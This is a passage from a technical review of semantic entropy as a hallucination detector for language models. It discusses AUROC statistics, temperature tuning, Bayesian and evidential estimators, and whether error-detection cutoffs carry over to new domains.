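Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random wrong answers both score higher than one random right answer, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random wrong answer scores higher than two random right ones. These terms account for the way AUROC compares pairs of answers, so that one unusual answer affects every pair it belongs to. A common approximation is $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$.

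An AUROC of 0.75 measured on 500 wrong and 500 right answers has a standard error of 0.015, so its 95% margin of error is about ±0.03. An uneven split widens the margin, to nearly ±0.06 with 100 wrong and 900 right answers. With 300 questions split evenly, the margin is about ±0.055.

Comparing two temperatures on the same questions is more precise than these margins suggest. If a sample of questions happens to contain many obvious errors, AUROC is likely to be high at both temperatures, and much of this luck cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. Writing $\sigma$ for the standard error of each AUROC and $\rho$ for the correlation between them, the standard error of the difference is

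$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions, the correlation $\rho$ between the two AUROCs is 0 and the margin on their difference is ±0.043. If both AUROCs are measured on the same 1,000 questions and their correlation is 0.8, the margin shrinks to ±0.019. The correlation has to be estimated from each experiment's data, for example by resampling the questions many times and recalculating both AUROCs each time.

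By this standard, the loss of 0.114 for Falcon-40B on SVAMP is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, even if the dataset had only 300. The loss of 0.008 for Mistral on Natural Questions could easily be noise. Many of the other losses are around 0.03, which is harder to judge without the correlation.

### The claim of parity with the oracle

Cecere and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that mixed temperatures achieve "statistical parity" with the oracle for every measure, model and dataset. Two problems affect this comparison in opposite directions.

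Choosing the oracle on the test questions gives it an unfair advantage. Suppose an experimenter tries ten equally good temperatures, with a standard error of 0.015 for each AUROC and a correlation of 0.8 between them. One temperature will still score highest by luck, and its AUROC will be about 0.01 too high on average. Every other strategy will then appear to lose about 0.01 against an oracle that isn't better. This bias also inflates the transfer losses, though the average loss of 0.04 for the temperature that does best on average is too large for this example to explain.

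Cecere and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle is an idealised target that ordinary tuning might not reach. A fairer baseline would be a temperature tuned on half of the questions and tested on the other half. Mixed temperatures might do better against that baseline than against the oracle.

Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there isn't one. If two AUROCs each have a margin of ±0.03, their intervals overlap even when the values differ by 0.05. On TriviaQA with Mistral, the oracle scores 0.824 and mixed temperatures score 0.754. This difference of 0.070 is nearly as large as the loss from the best average temperature, and it counts as parity mainly because the intervals are wide.

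Showing that two strategies are practically equal requires deciding in advance on the largest acceptable difference. If the limit is 0.02, the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie between −0.02 and 0.02. With a paired margin of ±0.019, a test on 1,000 questions could establish this only if the observed difference were almost exactly zero.

Mixed temperatures scored below the oracle in 55 of the 68 comparisons, though for semantic entropy the average gap was small, at 0.024. Some of that gap comes from luck in the choice of oracle. With Mistral, however, the average gap was 0.048, and mixed temperatures scored lower on all four datasets. So mixed temperatures seem a reasonable choice for someone who has no graded answers in the new domain, but the results don't show that tuning would be pointless for someone who has them.

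### Other subjects and formats

Many evaluations test semantic entropy on a wide range of tasks without varying the temperature. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, applied sixteen detection methods to 17 datasets, including code, summaries and step-by-step mathematics. They drew five samples per question at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9 throughout. These are some of the AUROCs they report for semantic entropy:

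| Dataset | Task | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K | Harder arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| HumanEval | Code | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| MBPP | Code | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| XSum | Summaries | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

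Semantic entropy does well on TriviaQA and is close to chance on GSM8K and XSum. The temperature may be wrong for those two tasks, but there are other likely causes. On GSM8K, with the same five samples from Llama 3.1, a score based only on the samples' probabilities had an AUROC of 0.76, and one based on how many words the samples share had 0.72. The samples therefore contained information about errors that semantic entropy didn't capture.

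Grouping may be part of the problem, because the samples on GSM8K are worked solutions, and two solutions that reach the same number by different steps may not entail each other. If all five samples fall into separate groups whether the final number is right or wrong, the groups can't help to find errors.

The weighting could also be at fault. Li and colleagues weight each sample by the probability of the whole sequence. If they don't divide the log-probability by the length, one long solution can be thousands of times as probable as the others. For example, if one solution has a log-probability of −40 and the other four have −50, the first gets more than 99.9% of the weight, and the entropy is almost zero even if all five disagree. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by averaging over tokens.

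The answer format matters even when the dataset has the same name. On SVAMP, Cecere and colleagues asked for sentence-length answers and got oracle AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.81. Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step solutions and got 0.50 to 0.69. Their models, grouping methods and temperatures also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the format.

The individual AUROCs may be unreliable for two reasons. First, HumanEval has only 164 problems, and Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves about 33 HumanEval problems. With 10 wrong and 23 right answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of about ±0.2, so the apparent success on code with two of the models may be luck. Second, none of the more than one thousand AUROCs they list is below 0.5, although many are close to it and some of those should fall below by chance. Li and colleagues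 may have reversed the scores that ranked answers backwards, in which case a reported 0.52 could have been 0.48 before the reversal.

### The same questions in other languages

Translating a dataset changes the domain while keeping the facts the same. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) translated questions about capitals, countries and official languages from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They tested two Mistral and two Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 20 samples at temperature 1 and graded a separate answer generated at temperature 0. The table gives averages over the four models.

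| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals: accuracy | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Capitals: AUROC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Countries: accuracy | 78% | 51% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Countries: AUROC | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Official languages: accuracy | 81% | 74% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Official languages: AUROC | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

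Accuracy drops sharply in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but AUROC falls much less, and for official languages it hardly changes. With the largest Llama model, AUROC is higher in Urdu (0.75) than in English (0.64). So semantic entropy isn't necessarily worse at finding mistakes in a domain where the model makes far more of them.

Grading errors may explain part of the drop in AUROC on questions about capitals, where it fell most. Datta and colleagues marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer, a rule that fails when a name has several spellings. When they checked 50 answers about capitals in each language, the grades from this rule matched a human grader's 90% of the time in English but only 80% to 82% in the other languages.

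If grading errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, they pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, and $b$ the share marked right that are really wrong. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5)(1-a-b)$$

If the true AUROC is 0.76, the measured value is 0.71 when both shares are 10% and 0.66 when both are 20%. That alone would produce about half of the average drop on capitals. The same problem could affect any comparison in which one domain is harder to grade than the other. In medicine, for example, a right answer may use a different name for the same drug.

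Datta and colleagues varied the number of samples but not the temperature. For three of the models, they computed semantic entropy with 10, 15 and 20 samples and reported the average AUROC with a standard error. The standard errors were mostly below 0.01 and never above 0.02 in any language, so doubling the number of samples from ten made little difference to error detection on these questions, even in languages where the models were usually wrong. But the questions ask for short names or a choice among four options, so they aren't the kind of open-ended task where Dai and colleagues found that entropy keeps rising well past ten samples.

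## Ways to reduce the dependence on chosen settings

Mixing several temperatures, as Monte Carlo Temperature does, requires no data from the new domain. Someone who has questions with known answers can instead fit the temperature to them. Other methods let the number of samples vary or estimate how much probability the sampled answers missed.

### Fitting one temperature

A fitted temperature can improve the ranking of questions, which AUROC measures, or the calibration of the model's confidence. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Calibration applies to the probability of the group that contains the graded answer, because entropy isn't a probability. Halving every confidence would change the calibration but not AUROC.

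Lamb and colleagues argue that earlier work focused on ranking and neglected calibration. They fit one temperature and apply it at every token. On question-answering tasks, they report that this consistently improves calibration, ranking and the resulting entropy compared with fixed rules of thumb. It also outperforms recalibration methods with more adjustable parameters, perhaps because a single parameter is harder to overfit.

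In its standard form, temperature scaling uses a calibration set of $m$ questions $x_i$ with right answers $y_i$. It chooses the temperature that gives the right answers the highest probability overall, by minimising the average log-loss:

$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\;-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P_T(y_i\mid x_i)$$

This requires the model's token probabilities, but not new samples at each temperature. If the right answer has several wordings, the result may also depend on which one is used as the reference.

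Minimising this loss doesn't guarantee a better ranking. The earlier dataset has 100 questions like A (two answers, at 0.6 and 0.4) and 100 like B (one answer at 0.8 and twenty at 0.01), and the leading answer is wrong only on ten B questions. If one of the rare answers is right on those ten, the best-fitting temperature is about 0.78, which lowers the average loss from 0.59 to 0.55. But below 0.86, A has higher entropy than B, so if the most likely answer is graded, AUROC falls from 0.76 at temperature 1 to 0.24 at the fitted temperature.

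The fitted temperature also depends on how often the model is right. For a dataset containing only questions like B, the best fit is 0.84 if the leading answer is right 90% of the time and 1.29 if it is right 60% of the time. Using 0.84 on the harder dataset would give a confidence of 0.9 for answers that are right 60% of the time.

A temperature fitted on trivia may therefore need refitting for medicine, even if the model's answer distributions look the same. In their abstract, Lamb and colleagues claim gains on question answering in general, but they make no claim about fitting the temperature on one dataset and using it on another.

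### Letting the number of samples vary

With a fixed number of samples, a system generates the same number of answers to every question, however uncertain it is. Ciosek and colleagues instead keep sampling answers to each question until their estimate of its semantic entropy is precise enough.

Their estimator starts from a Dirichlet prior, which amounts to adding $\alpha$ imaginary answers to each of the $K$ meanings the model might produce. If $c_j$ of the $N$ real answers have meaning $j$, the expected entropy is

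$$\mathbb{E}[h]=\psi(N+K\alpha+1)-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{c_j+\alpha}{N+K\alpha}\,\psi(c_j+\alpha+1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large values. Suppose that ten samples all agree and $\alpha=1$. The discrete score is zero, but the expected entropy is 0.25 if the question has two possible meanings, 0.84 if it has five, and 2.31 if it has 21. Question B has 21 meanings and an entropy of 1.10, so even the correct $K$ can give an estimate that is far too high. The twenty imaginary answers for unseen meanings outnumber the ten real answers. A smaller $\alpha$ would reduce this effect, but $\alpha$ is itself a setting.

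Since nobody knows $K$ in advance, Ciosek and colleagues use the number of meanings that training questions produce to estimate how likely each value of $K$ is. For a new question, they rule out values smaller than the number of meanings already observed and average the entropy estimates over the remaining values.

The estimator also uses the model's own probabilities. A meaning is at least as probable as its distinct sampled wordings combined. If a question has two possible meanings and one sampled answer has a probability of 0.95, the entropy can't exceed 0.20. The estimator can therefore be useful with a single sample. The constraint is much weaker for long answers, because a 30-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of only 0.04.

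Sampling stops when the variance of the estimated entropy falls below a chosen limit. (An earlier version of the paper reverses this inequality.) Questions whose entropy is more uncertain therefore get more samples. Ciosek and colleagues describe these as the harder questions, but they aren't always. With two possible meanings and $\alpha=1$, five samples that all agree leave a variance of 0.037, while a 3–2 split leaves only 0.009. The question with unanimous answers would get more samples because entropy changes faster with the answer probabilities near certainty than near an even split. A high answer probability can prevent this, since the variance can't exceed 0.01 if the unanimous answer has a probability of at least 0.95.

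Ciosek and colleagues tested the estimator with Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral models on TriviaQA, SQuAD, SVAMP and Natural Questions. These are the average AUROCs over the twelve combinations in the earlier version, using the same number of samples for every question:

| Samples per question | Bayesian estimate | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

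Most of the benefit comes when very few samples are drawn. The paper's margins of error reflect only variation between samples, since the scores that don't depend on sampling have a margin of ±0.000. These margins don't account for chance in which questions are in the test set, so a difference of 0.01 on one dataset could be noise.

In the published version of their paper, Ciosek and colleagues claim that with the variable budget they need 53% of the samples Farquhar and colleagues used to get the same AUROC, or about five per question instead of ten. The figure in the earlier version was 59%.

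This saving depends on a prior fitted to the same kind of question. For each model and dataset, Ciosek and colleagues estimated the number of meanings from the first 200 questions and tested on the other 800. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a prior fitted to trivia would work on biomedical questions. The prior gives zero probability to any $K$ above the largest in its training data, so one fitted to trivia could fail badly on coding problems, where the samples may contain more distinct meanings.

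Fitting a new prior requires many samples, though nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong. The datasets contain 100 answers per question, so 200 training questions come to 20,000 answers. If the prior uses them all and each later question needs 4.7 fewer samples, it takes about 4,300 questions to save as many samples as the fitting used. Fitting the prior on fewer answers would require less sampling but miss more of the rare meanings.

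The temperature still has to be chosen. Ciosek and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the samples and 0.1 for the graded answer, and didn't tune either because generating the answers took a lot of compute. A different sampling temperature would change how many meanings appear in the samples, so the prior would also need refitting.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, also stop sampling once the estimate is certain enough. They alter parts of the answers to find other meanings, then reweight the results to account for the alterations. At low sampling budgets, they report needing about 50% fewer samples than existing methods on four question-answering datasets. Altering answers might help with questions that have many rare meanings, but those meanings improve error detection only if they predict mistakes.

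### Allowing for answers that never appeared

The model's probabilities can also show how much the sample has missed. If the distinct sampled answers have a total probability of 0.4, the answers that weren't sampled have the other 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues' estimator discards this information when it rescales the probabilities of the observed groups to sum to one.

Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show the effect with a question about whose coronation William Walton wrote "Crown Imperial" for. In one scenario, the sampled answers have probabilities of 0.5 for George VI and 0.1 each for Queen Elizabeth II, Queen Elizabeth and Edward VIII. In the other, all four probabilities are half as large. The rescaled probabilities are identical, so semantic entropy is 1.07 in both cases, although the unseen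 answers have a probability of 0.2 in the first scenario and 0.6 in the second. (The paper prints a semantic entropy of 2, but its probabilities give 1.55 bits, which is 1.07 with natural logarithms.)

Evidential semantic entropy keeps the unseen probability and divides it evenly among the observed meanings and one extra category for everything else. If there are $k$ unrelated groups and the unseen probability is $u$, each group's probability becomes

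$$P'(c)=P(c)+\frac{u}{k+1}$$

and the extra category gets $u/(k+1)$. The score is the entropy of these new probabilities.

The method also accounts for vague answers. "Queen Elizabeth" could mean Elizabeth II or another Queen Elizabeth, so the method splits that answer's probability equally between the two. With both adjustments, the two scenarios score 1.27 and 1.52.

This can separate questions whose samples all agree. In two examples from TriviaQA, Falcon-40B-Instruct wrongly named Charles Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff and correctly answered "albedo" to a question about reflectivity. Semantic entropy is zero for both, but the unseen probability is 0.202 for the wrong answer and 0.099 for the right one. The new scores are 0.33 and 0.20, so the wrong answer is correctly rated as more uncertain.

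However, a single extra category can't represent a long tail of rare answers. For question B, ten samples typically contain the main answer and two rare ones, leaving an unseen probability of 0.18. Evidential semantic entropy is then 0.60, well below the true 1.10 and slightly below the discrete score of 0.64. A's score is still 0.67, so B is still wrongly ranked below A. For the same sample, the coverage correction described earlier gives B a score of 1.00 and ranks it first.

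Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues ran 40 experiments with ten Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on four datasets. They asked for very short answers and sampled five per question at temperature 1, with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50. The table lists two AUROC values for three of the models, first for ordinary semantic entropy and then for the evidential version.

| Model | Natural Questions | SQuAD | SVAMP | TriviaQA |
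|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.755, 0.775 | 0.776, 0.773 | 0.860, 0.886 | 0.817, 0.832 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.715, 0.722 | 0.763, 0.791 | 0.839, 0.856 | 0.746, 0.774 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 0.727, 0.740 | 0.774, 0.786 | 0.840, 0.850 | 0.786, 0.804 |

The average gain in the table is 0.016, with eleven increases and one small decrease. Each AUROC has a margin of 0.02 to 0.03, so the consistency of the gains is stronger evidence than any single gain. Over all 40 experiments, the method won significantly more often than each of the seven alternatives. However, the significance test treats the experiments as independent, even though they share datasets and model families. Among instruction-trained models alone, the method's advantage over kernel language entropy wasn't significant.

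The unseen probability is sometimes a good score by itself. With Llama 2 7B on SVAMP, its AUROC was 0.892, higher than both versions of semantic entropy. But with Falcon-40B-Instruct on TriviaQA, its AUROC was only 0.725, so it isn't a reliable replacement for grouping.

The method works less well for long answers, whose probabilities are so small that nearly all the probability counts as unseen. As the unseen probability $u$ approaches 1, the score approaches $\log(k+1)$, which depends only on the number of groups, $k$. This can happen even with short answers. For a TriviaQA question about the mountain peak farthest from the Earth's centre, the unseen probability was 0.998 and the score was 1.79, the highest possible value for six categories.

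Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge the problem with long answers. Averaging the probability per token wouldn't solve it, because the answers' probabilities would no longer sum to one. For the same reason, the calculation has to include the probability of the token that ends each answer. Ciosek and colleagues found that Farquhar and colleagues' code omitted this token's probability, so the total occasionally exceeded one. In the evidential method, a total above one would make the unseen probability negative.

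The method needs no data from the new domain, but the temperature still affects the result. At a lower temperature, the leading answers have more probability, so less remains unseen. Tokens removed by top-p truncation can never appear in a sample, and their probability counts as unseen only if the calculation uses the model's probabilities from before truncation.

### Cutoffs from other data

A cutoff can stop working in a new domain even if the scores still rank answers equally well. Suppose the scores of right trivia answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of wrong ones between 0.5 and 1.5. AUROC is 0.875, and a cutoff of 0.7 catches 80% of the wrong answers while rejecting 30% of the right ones. If every score in a new domain is 40% lower, AUROC is still 0.875, but the same cutoff catches only 33% of the wrong answers. If every score is 0.3 higher, the cutoff catches all the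 wrong answers but also rejects 60% of the right ones.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* for 19 uncertainty scores, using Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. For each target from 0% to 100%, they used 500 calibration questions to find the cutoff that caught that share of wrong answers. They then applied each cutoff to 1,000 TriviaQA questions and measured the gap between the share of wrong answers caught and the target. The table gives the average gap over all targets, so 0.05 means five percentage points.

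| Score | Model | Cutoff from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Llama 3 8B | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Kernel language entropy | Llama 3 8B | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.173 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.076 | 0.056 | 0.115 |
| P(True) | Llama 3 8B | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |

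Semantic entropy was one of only four scores whose error stayed below 0.10 in every case. For Llama, a cutoff set on mathematics had about twice the error on trivia as a cutoff set on trivia, which is a fairly good result. For GPT-4o-mini, the cutoff from TriviaQA did worst, possibly because the calibration set contained too few wrong answers. With 100 wrong answers, the share caught at a given cutoff has a standard error of up to 0.05.

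But a useless score can also have a low error in this test. A random number between 0 and 1 would have almost no error, because any cutoff would catch about the same share of wrong answers in every domain, yet its AUROC would be 0.5. The test also doesn't measure how many right answers the cutoff rejects, and the average doesn't show whether a cutoff caught too many wrong answers or too few. A system needs both a score that ranks answers well and a cutoff that suits the new domain.

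Bakman and colleagues recommend choosing the cutoff on data that resembles the questions in actual use, which can require grading hundreds of answers. If a cutoff catches 80% of wrong answers, estimating that share to within eight percentage points requires about 96 wrong answers. Finding that many means grading about 480 answers if the model is wrong 20% of the time.

Without graded answers, one can still collect some questions from the new domain and set the cutoff to reject the most uncertain 20%. This controls how often the system declines to answer but not how many errors get through. If the model is wrong on half the questions in the new domain, the system will still accept wrong answers to at least 30% of all questions.

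The cutoff also has to be set using the same prompt it will be applied to. When Bakman and colleagues added an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation, many scores became worse at ranking answers. With GPT-4o-mini, ranking worsened most for scores based on the model's probabilities and less for scores that compare samples. Typing errors and unrelated earlier questions in the conversation had little effect on most scores. These tests measured ranking, so the effect on a fixed cutoff could be larger.

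### What takes the place of a chosen setting

Each remedy replaces a chosen setting with data or an assumption, and leaves other choices open.

| Remedy | What replaces the chosen setting | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature | A calibration set with known answers | Number of samples |
| Bayesian estimator | A prior over the number of meanings | Temperature, $\alpha$ and the variance limit |
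| Evidential semantic entropy | An even division of the unseen probability | Temperature and number of samples |
| Mixed temperatures | A range of temperatures | The range and the number of samples |
| Refitted cutoff | Graded answers from the new domain | The share of errors to catch |

Some of these remedies are hard to combine. The Bayesian estimator assumes that all the samples come from one distribution, which isn't true of samples drawn at mixed temperatures. Evidential semantic entropy has a similar problem, because the same answer has a different probability at each temperature, so there is no single unseen probability to calculate. A fitted temperature is compatible with both methods, but it has to be fitted before the prior, which depends on it, and the cutoff has to be fitted last because it depends on both.

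## What success at tuned settings shows about the measure

A high AUROC at a tuned temperature shows that semantic entropy predicted errors on those questions at that temperature. It doesn't settle whether the score measures the model's uncertainty, because a search over settings may find one that suits the benchmark for some other reason. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A measure of a model's uncertainty should predict the model's errors across reasonable settings and kinds of question.
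2. Semantic entropy predicts errors well only at settings that someone chose for each benchmark.
3. Its success may therefore reflect features of the benchmarks instead of the model's uncertainty.

The sceptic accepts that the score reflects how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, but doubts that these differences show how uncertain the model is.

### Whether uncertainty has to predict errors

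"Reasonable settings" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the results. An experimenter can fairly exclude very low temperatures, at which Lin and colleagues don't expect such measures to work, and very high ones, at which the grouping model fails on incoherent answers. But excluding every temperature with a low AUROC would guarantee success.

The requirement that the score should work for every kind of question is harder to defend. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to each of 50 questions and splits its answers evenly between two meanings on each of another 50. Semantic entropy is 0 for the consistent questions and 0.69 for the split ones. In one domain, the consistent answers are all correct, and each split question has one correct meaning and one wrong one. If the graded answer is drawn separately, the model gets about 25 questions wrong and AUROC is 0.83.

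In another domain, both answers to every divided question are right, and half of the consistent answers are misconceptions. The model again gets 25 questions wrong, but the AUROC is 0.17. The answer distributions are the same in both domains, so even a perfect measure of uncertainty would have these two AUROCs.

*Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) makes a similar point with the question "What is a date?" A model might describe a fruit, a calendar day and a romantic meeting, all adequate answers. Its semantic entropy would be as high as that of a model whose equally varied answers include bad ones. A third model might give nearly the same nonsensical answer every time and have low semantic entropy. Ilia and Aziz conclude that semantic entropy suits questions whose right answers all share one meaning, not that the measure is flawed.

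The requirement is therefore reasonable only in domains where all correct answers to a question share one meaning and most of the model's errors come from uncertainty. Trivia and arithmetic meet the first condition fairly well, but biomedical questions with many reference answers may not.

### Whether it works only when tuned

The results from Cecere and colleagues contradict the strong version of this claim. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.764 at the oracle temperature and 0.711 at a randomly chosen one. Choosing at random therefore kept 80% of the score's advantage over guessing, even though the choices included 0.1, which is arguably unreasonably low. The lowest average for any combination was 0.636. The 2024 *Nature* article also reported good average results across five datasets with one fixed protocol.

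In the 2023 experiments, a temperature of 0.5 was best for both semantic entropy and length-corrected entropy, so tuning doesn't explain why semantic entropy did better. Kuhn and colleagues point out that earlier work had used a temperature of 1 for entropies that ignore meaning, which they think would have made length-corrected entropy perform much worse. If they had tuned the temperature only for semantic entropy, part of its lead would have come from the tuning.

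A weaker version of the claim is true, since the score can perform much worse at a poorly chosen temperature. *OpenHalDet* also reports near-chance performance on worked arithmetic solutions and summaries, but those results come from a single temperature, so they don't show that tuning would have helped.

A small experiment in *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the grouping caused some of the trouble on arithmetic. They sampled five answers at a temperature of 0.7 for all their tasks, using two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models. For 50 problems from GSM8K, they compared only the final numbers. The entropy of these numbers had an AUROC of 0.680, while *OpenHalDet* reported 0.50 to 0.55 for semantic entropy on the same dataset. The models and temperatures differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the higher score is what one would expect if answers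 with the same final number had been put in separate groups because their working differed.

The same setting gave an AUROC of 0.656 on 50 multiple-choice questions and 0.963 on 30 instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits. The second figure does not measure how well grouping by meaning works in this unfamiliar domain, because Arana and colleagues grouped the responses only by whether they satisfied the constraint. Two sentences about the weather with quite different meanings would share a group if neither contained a digit. Grouping by meaning could have given high entropy to many correct responses.

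The check for digits also shows whether a response is right, so nobody would need entropy to find the errors. Since GPT-4o made no mistakes on these tasks, the figure depends on the errors of three models on 30 prompts. It shows that the models rarely broke a constraint all five times, which is little evidence about semantic entropy in general.

### Fitting the questions or the kind of question

A tuned setting could suit only the particular questions in a benchmark, or that kind of question in general. Only new questions of the same kind can show which is true. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test on systems that answer questions about a passage. Researchers had spent years improving these systems on SQuAD, so the systems might have adapted to its test questions, which is called adaptive overfitting.

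Miller and colleagues wrote new questions by nearly the same procedure, using Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They then ran more than 100 existing systems without changing them. For a system's loss $L$ on the old test questions $S$ and the new ones $S'$, which come from distributions $D$ and $D'$, the difference has three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

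The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old questions, the second is the effect of changing the kind of question, and the third is chance in the choice of new questions.

Miller and colleagues measured performance by F1, a score out of 100 for the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. The systems did about as well on new Wikipedia questions as on the old ones, so the researchers found no evidence of adaptive overfitting. But F1 fell by an average of 3.8 points on questions from the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each source themselves, and their own scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the new questions were not much harder for people.

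This suggests that a temperature tuned on TriviaQA is more likely to be wrong for a different kind of question than for new trivia. Choosing one or two numbers also leaves less room for overfitting than years of work on a model. In the earlier example, luck made the best of ten equally good temperatures look about 0.01 better than it was, and with 25 settings this would rise only to about 0.013. The effect is this small only if the benchmark is large enough. With a standard error of 0.1, which is realistic for a test set of about 33 coding problems, luck would add about 0.09.

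The best systems on the old SQuAD questions also tended to be the best on the new sources, even though their level of performance did not carry over. Each extra point of F1 on the old test went with 0.92 to 1.36 extra points on the new ones. With semantic entropy, AUROC can also fall in a new domain while the tuned temperature remains a good choice. An experiment therefore has to report both the AUROC at the transferred setting and the best AUROC available in the new domain.

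### Other explanations for a high AUROC

The sceptic could rely partly on how well a simple count of meanings does. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments, the count scored 0.79 on TriviaQA, against 0.83 for semantic entropy, and 0.66 on CoQA, against 0.77. Its advantage over chance was therefore 88% of semantic entropy's on TriviaQA but only 59% on CoQA. McCabe and colleagues later found that some estimated counts rank errors at least as well as entropy does.

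These counts describe the model's own answers rather than the benchmark, so they can't replace uncertainty as the explanation. An unsure model tends to produce more meanings, and counting them is a cruder way than entropy to detect this. The results do undermine the idea that the entropy formula is essential. Better alternative explanations are features a question has whether or not a model is asked it, such as the number of acceptable answers, the length of a normal answer and the question's difficulty.

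Having several acceptable answers should usually lower AUROC, because questions the model answers correctly can then have high entropy. It can raise AUROC if the reference list is incomplete. Suppose a question about the size of a jury accepts only 12, though 6 is also right in some jurisdictions. A model that alternates between 12 and 6 has high entropy and is sometimes marked wrong. This counts as a correctly predicted error, even though the reference list was missing a valid answer.

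Ilia and Aziz compared semantic entropy with ProbAR, the share of a model's samples that a judge considers adequate. They drew ten samples per question from OPT models and graded the most likely answer, built up one token at a time. The judge was usually a newer language model, which didn't see the reference answers. On a reading-comprehension dataset with 123 ambiguous and 123 unambiguous questions, ProbAR generally had the higher AUROC on both kinds. It also did better on 1,070 ambiguous general-knowledge questions with every OPT model except the 13-billion-parameter one.

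Ilia and Aziz think ProbAR's advantage on the unambiguous questions, which ambiguity can't explain, came from detecting confident errors. If a model always gives the same wrong answer and the judge marks it wrong, ProbAR is zero, which correctly predicts an error even though the model isn't uncertain. A score can therefore get better at predicting errors by using another model's knowledge, without measuring the first model's uncertainty any better.

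The comparison may also understate how well semantic entropy does. Ilia and Aziz divided each entropy by the maximum possible for the number of meanings observed, because they found that AUROC could otherwise be misleading. After this adjustment, ten answers split evenly between two meanings get the highest possible uncertainty, and so do ten answers with ten different meanings. This removes much of the information in the number of meanings, which predicted errors well on TriviaQA.

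Nguyen and colleagues found that longer answers tend to form more groups, and a grader may also be more likely to mark them wrong. Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer if its overlap score was above 0.3, based on the longest sequence of words it shared with the reference in the same order, allowing gaps. In the usual form of this score, a correct six-word answer to a question with a one-word reference scores 2/7, or 0.29, and fails, while a five-word answer scores 0.33 and passes. If longer answers also have higher entropy, entropy will appear to predict errors that are really grading mistakes.

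In the same experiments, correcting the entropy for length had a large effect on CoQA, where answer lengths vary, but none on TriviaQA, where nearly all reference answers are at most a few words long. Length is therefore a weak explanation for the success on TriviaQA, but a more plausible one for CoQA.

A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones can reach an AUROC of 0.81, as an earlier example showed, even though it contains no information about the particular model. An obscure question might lead to varied answers and frequent mistakes in almost every model, so semantic entropy might just be a compute-heavy way to detect obscurity.

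An experimenter could test this by comparing questions of equal difficulty, but the measure of difficulty can't come from the same model. If the graded answer is a random draw and the model gets every question in the comparison right exactly 70% of the time, chance alone determines which ones it gets wrong. Every score then has an expected AUROC of 0.5, even a perfect measure of uncertainty. A fairer measure of difficulty is the share of other models, or of people, who answer correctly. If semantic entropy still predicts this model's errors among questions that are equally hard for the others, it reflects more than general difficulty.

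### Replies to the sceptic

Fitting a sampling temperature, as Lamb and colleagues do, could be ordinary calibration. A new thermometer that reads 2 °C in melting ice still measures temperature, but it needs to be calibrated.

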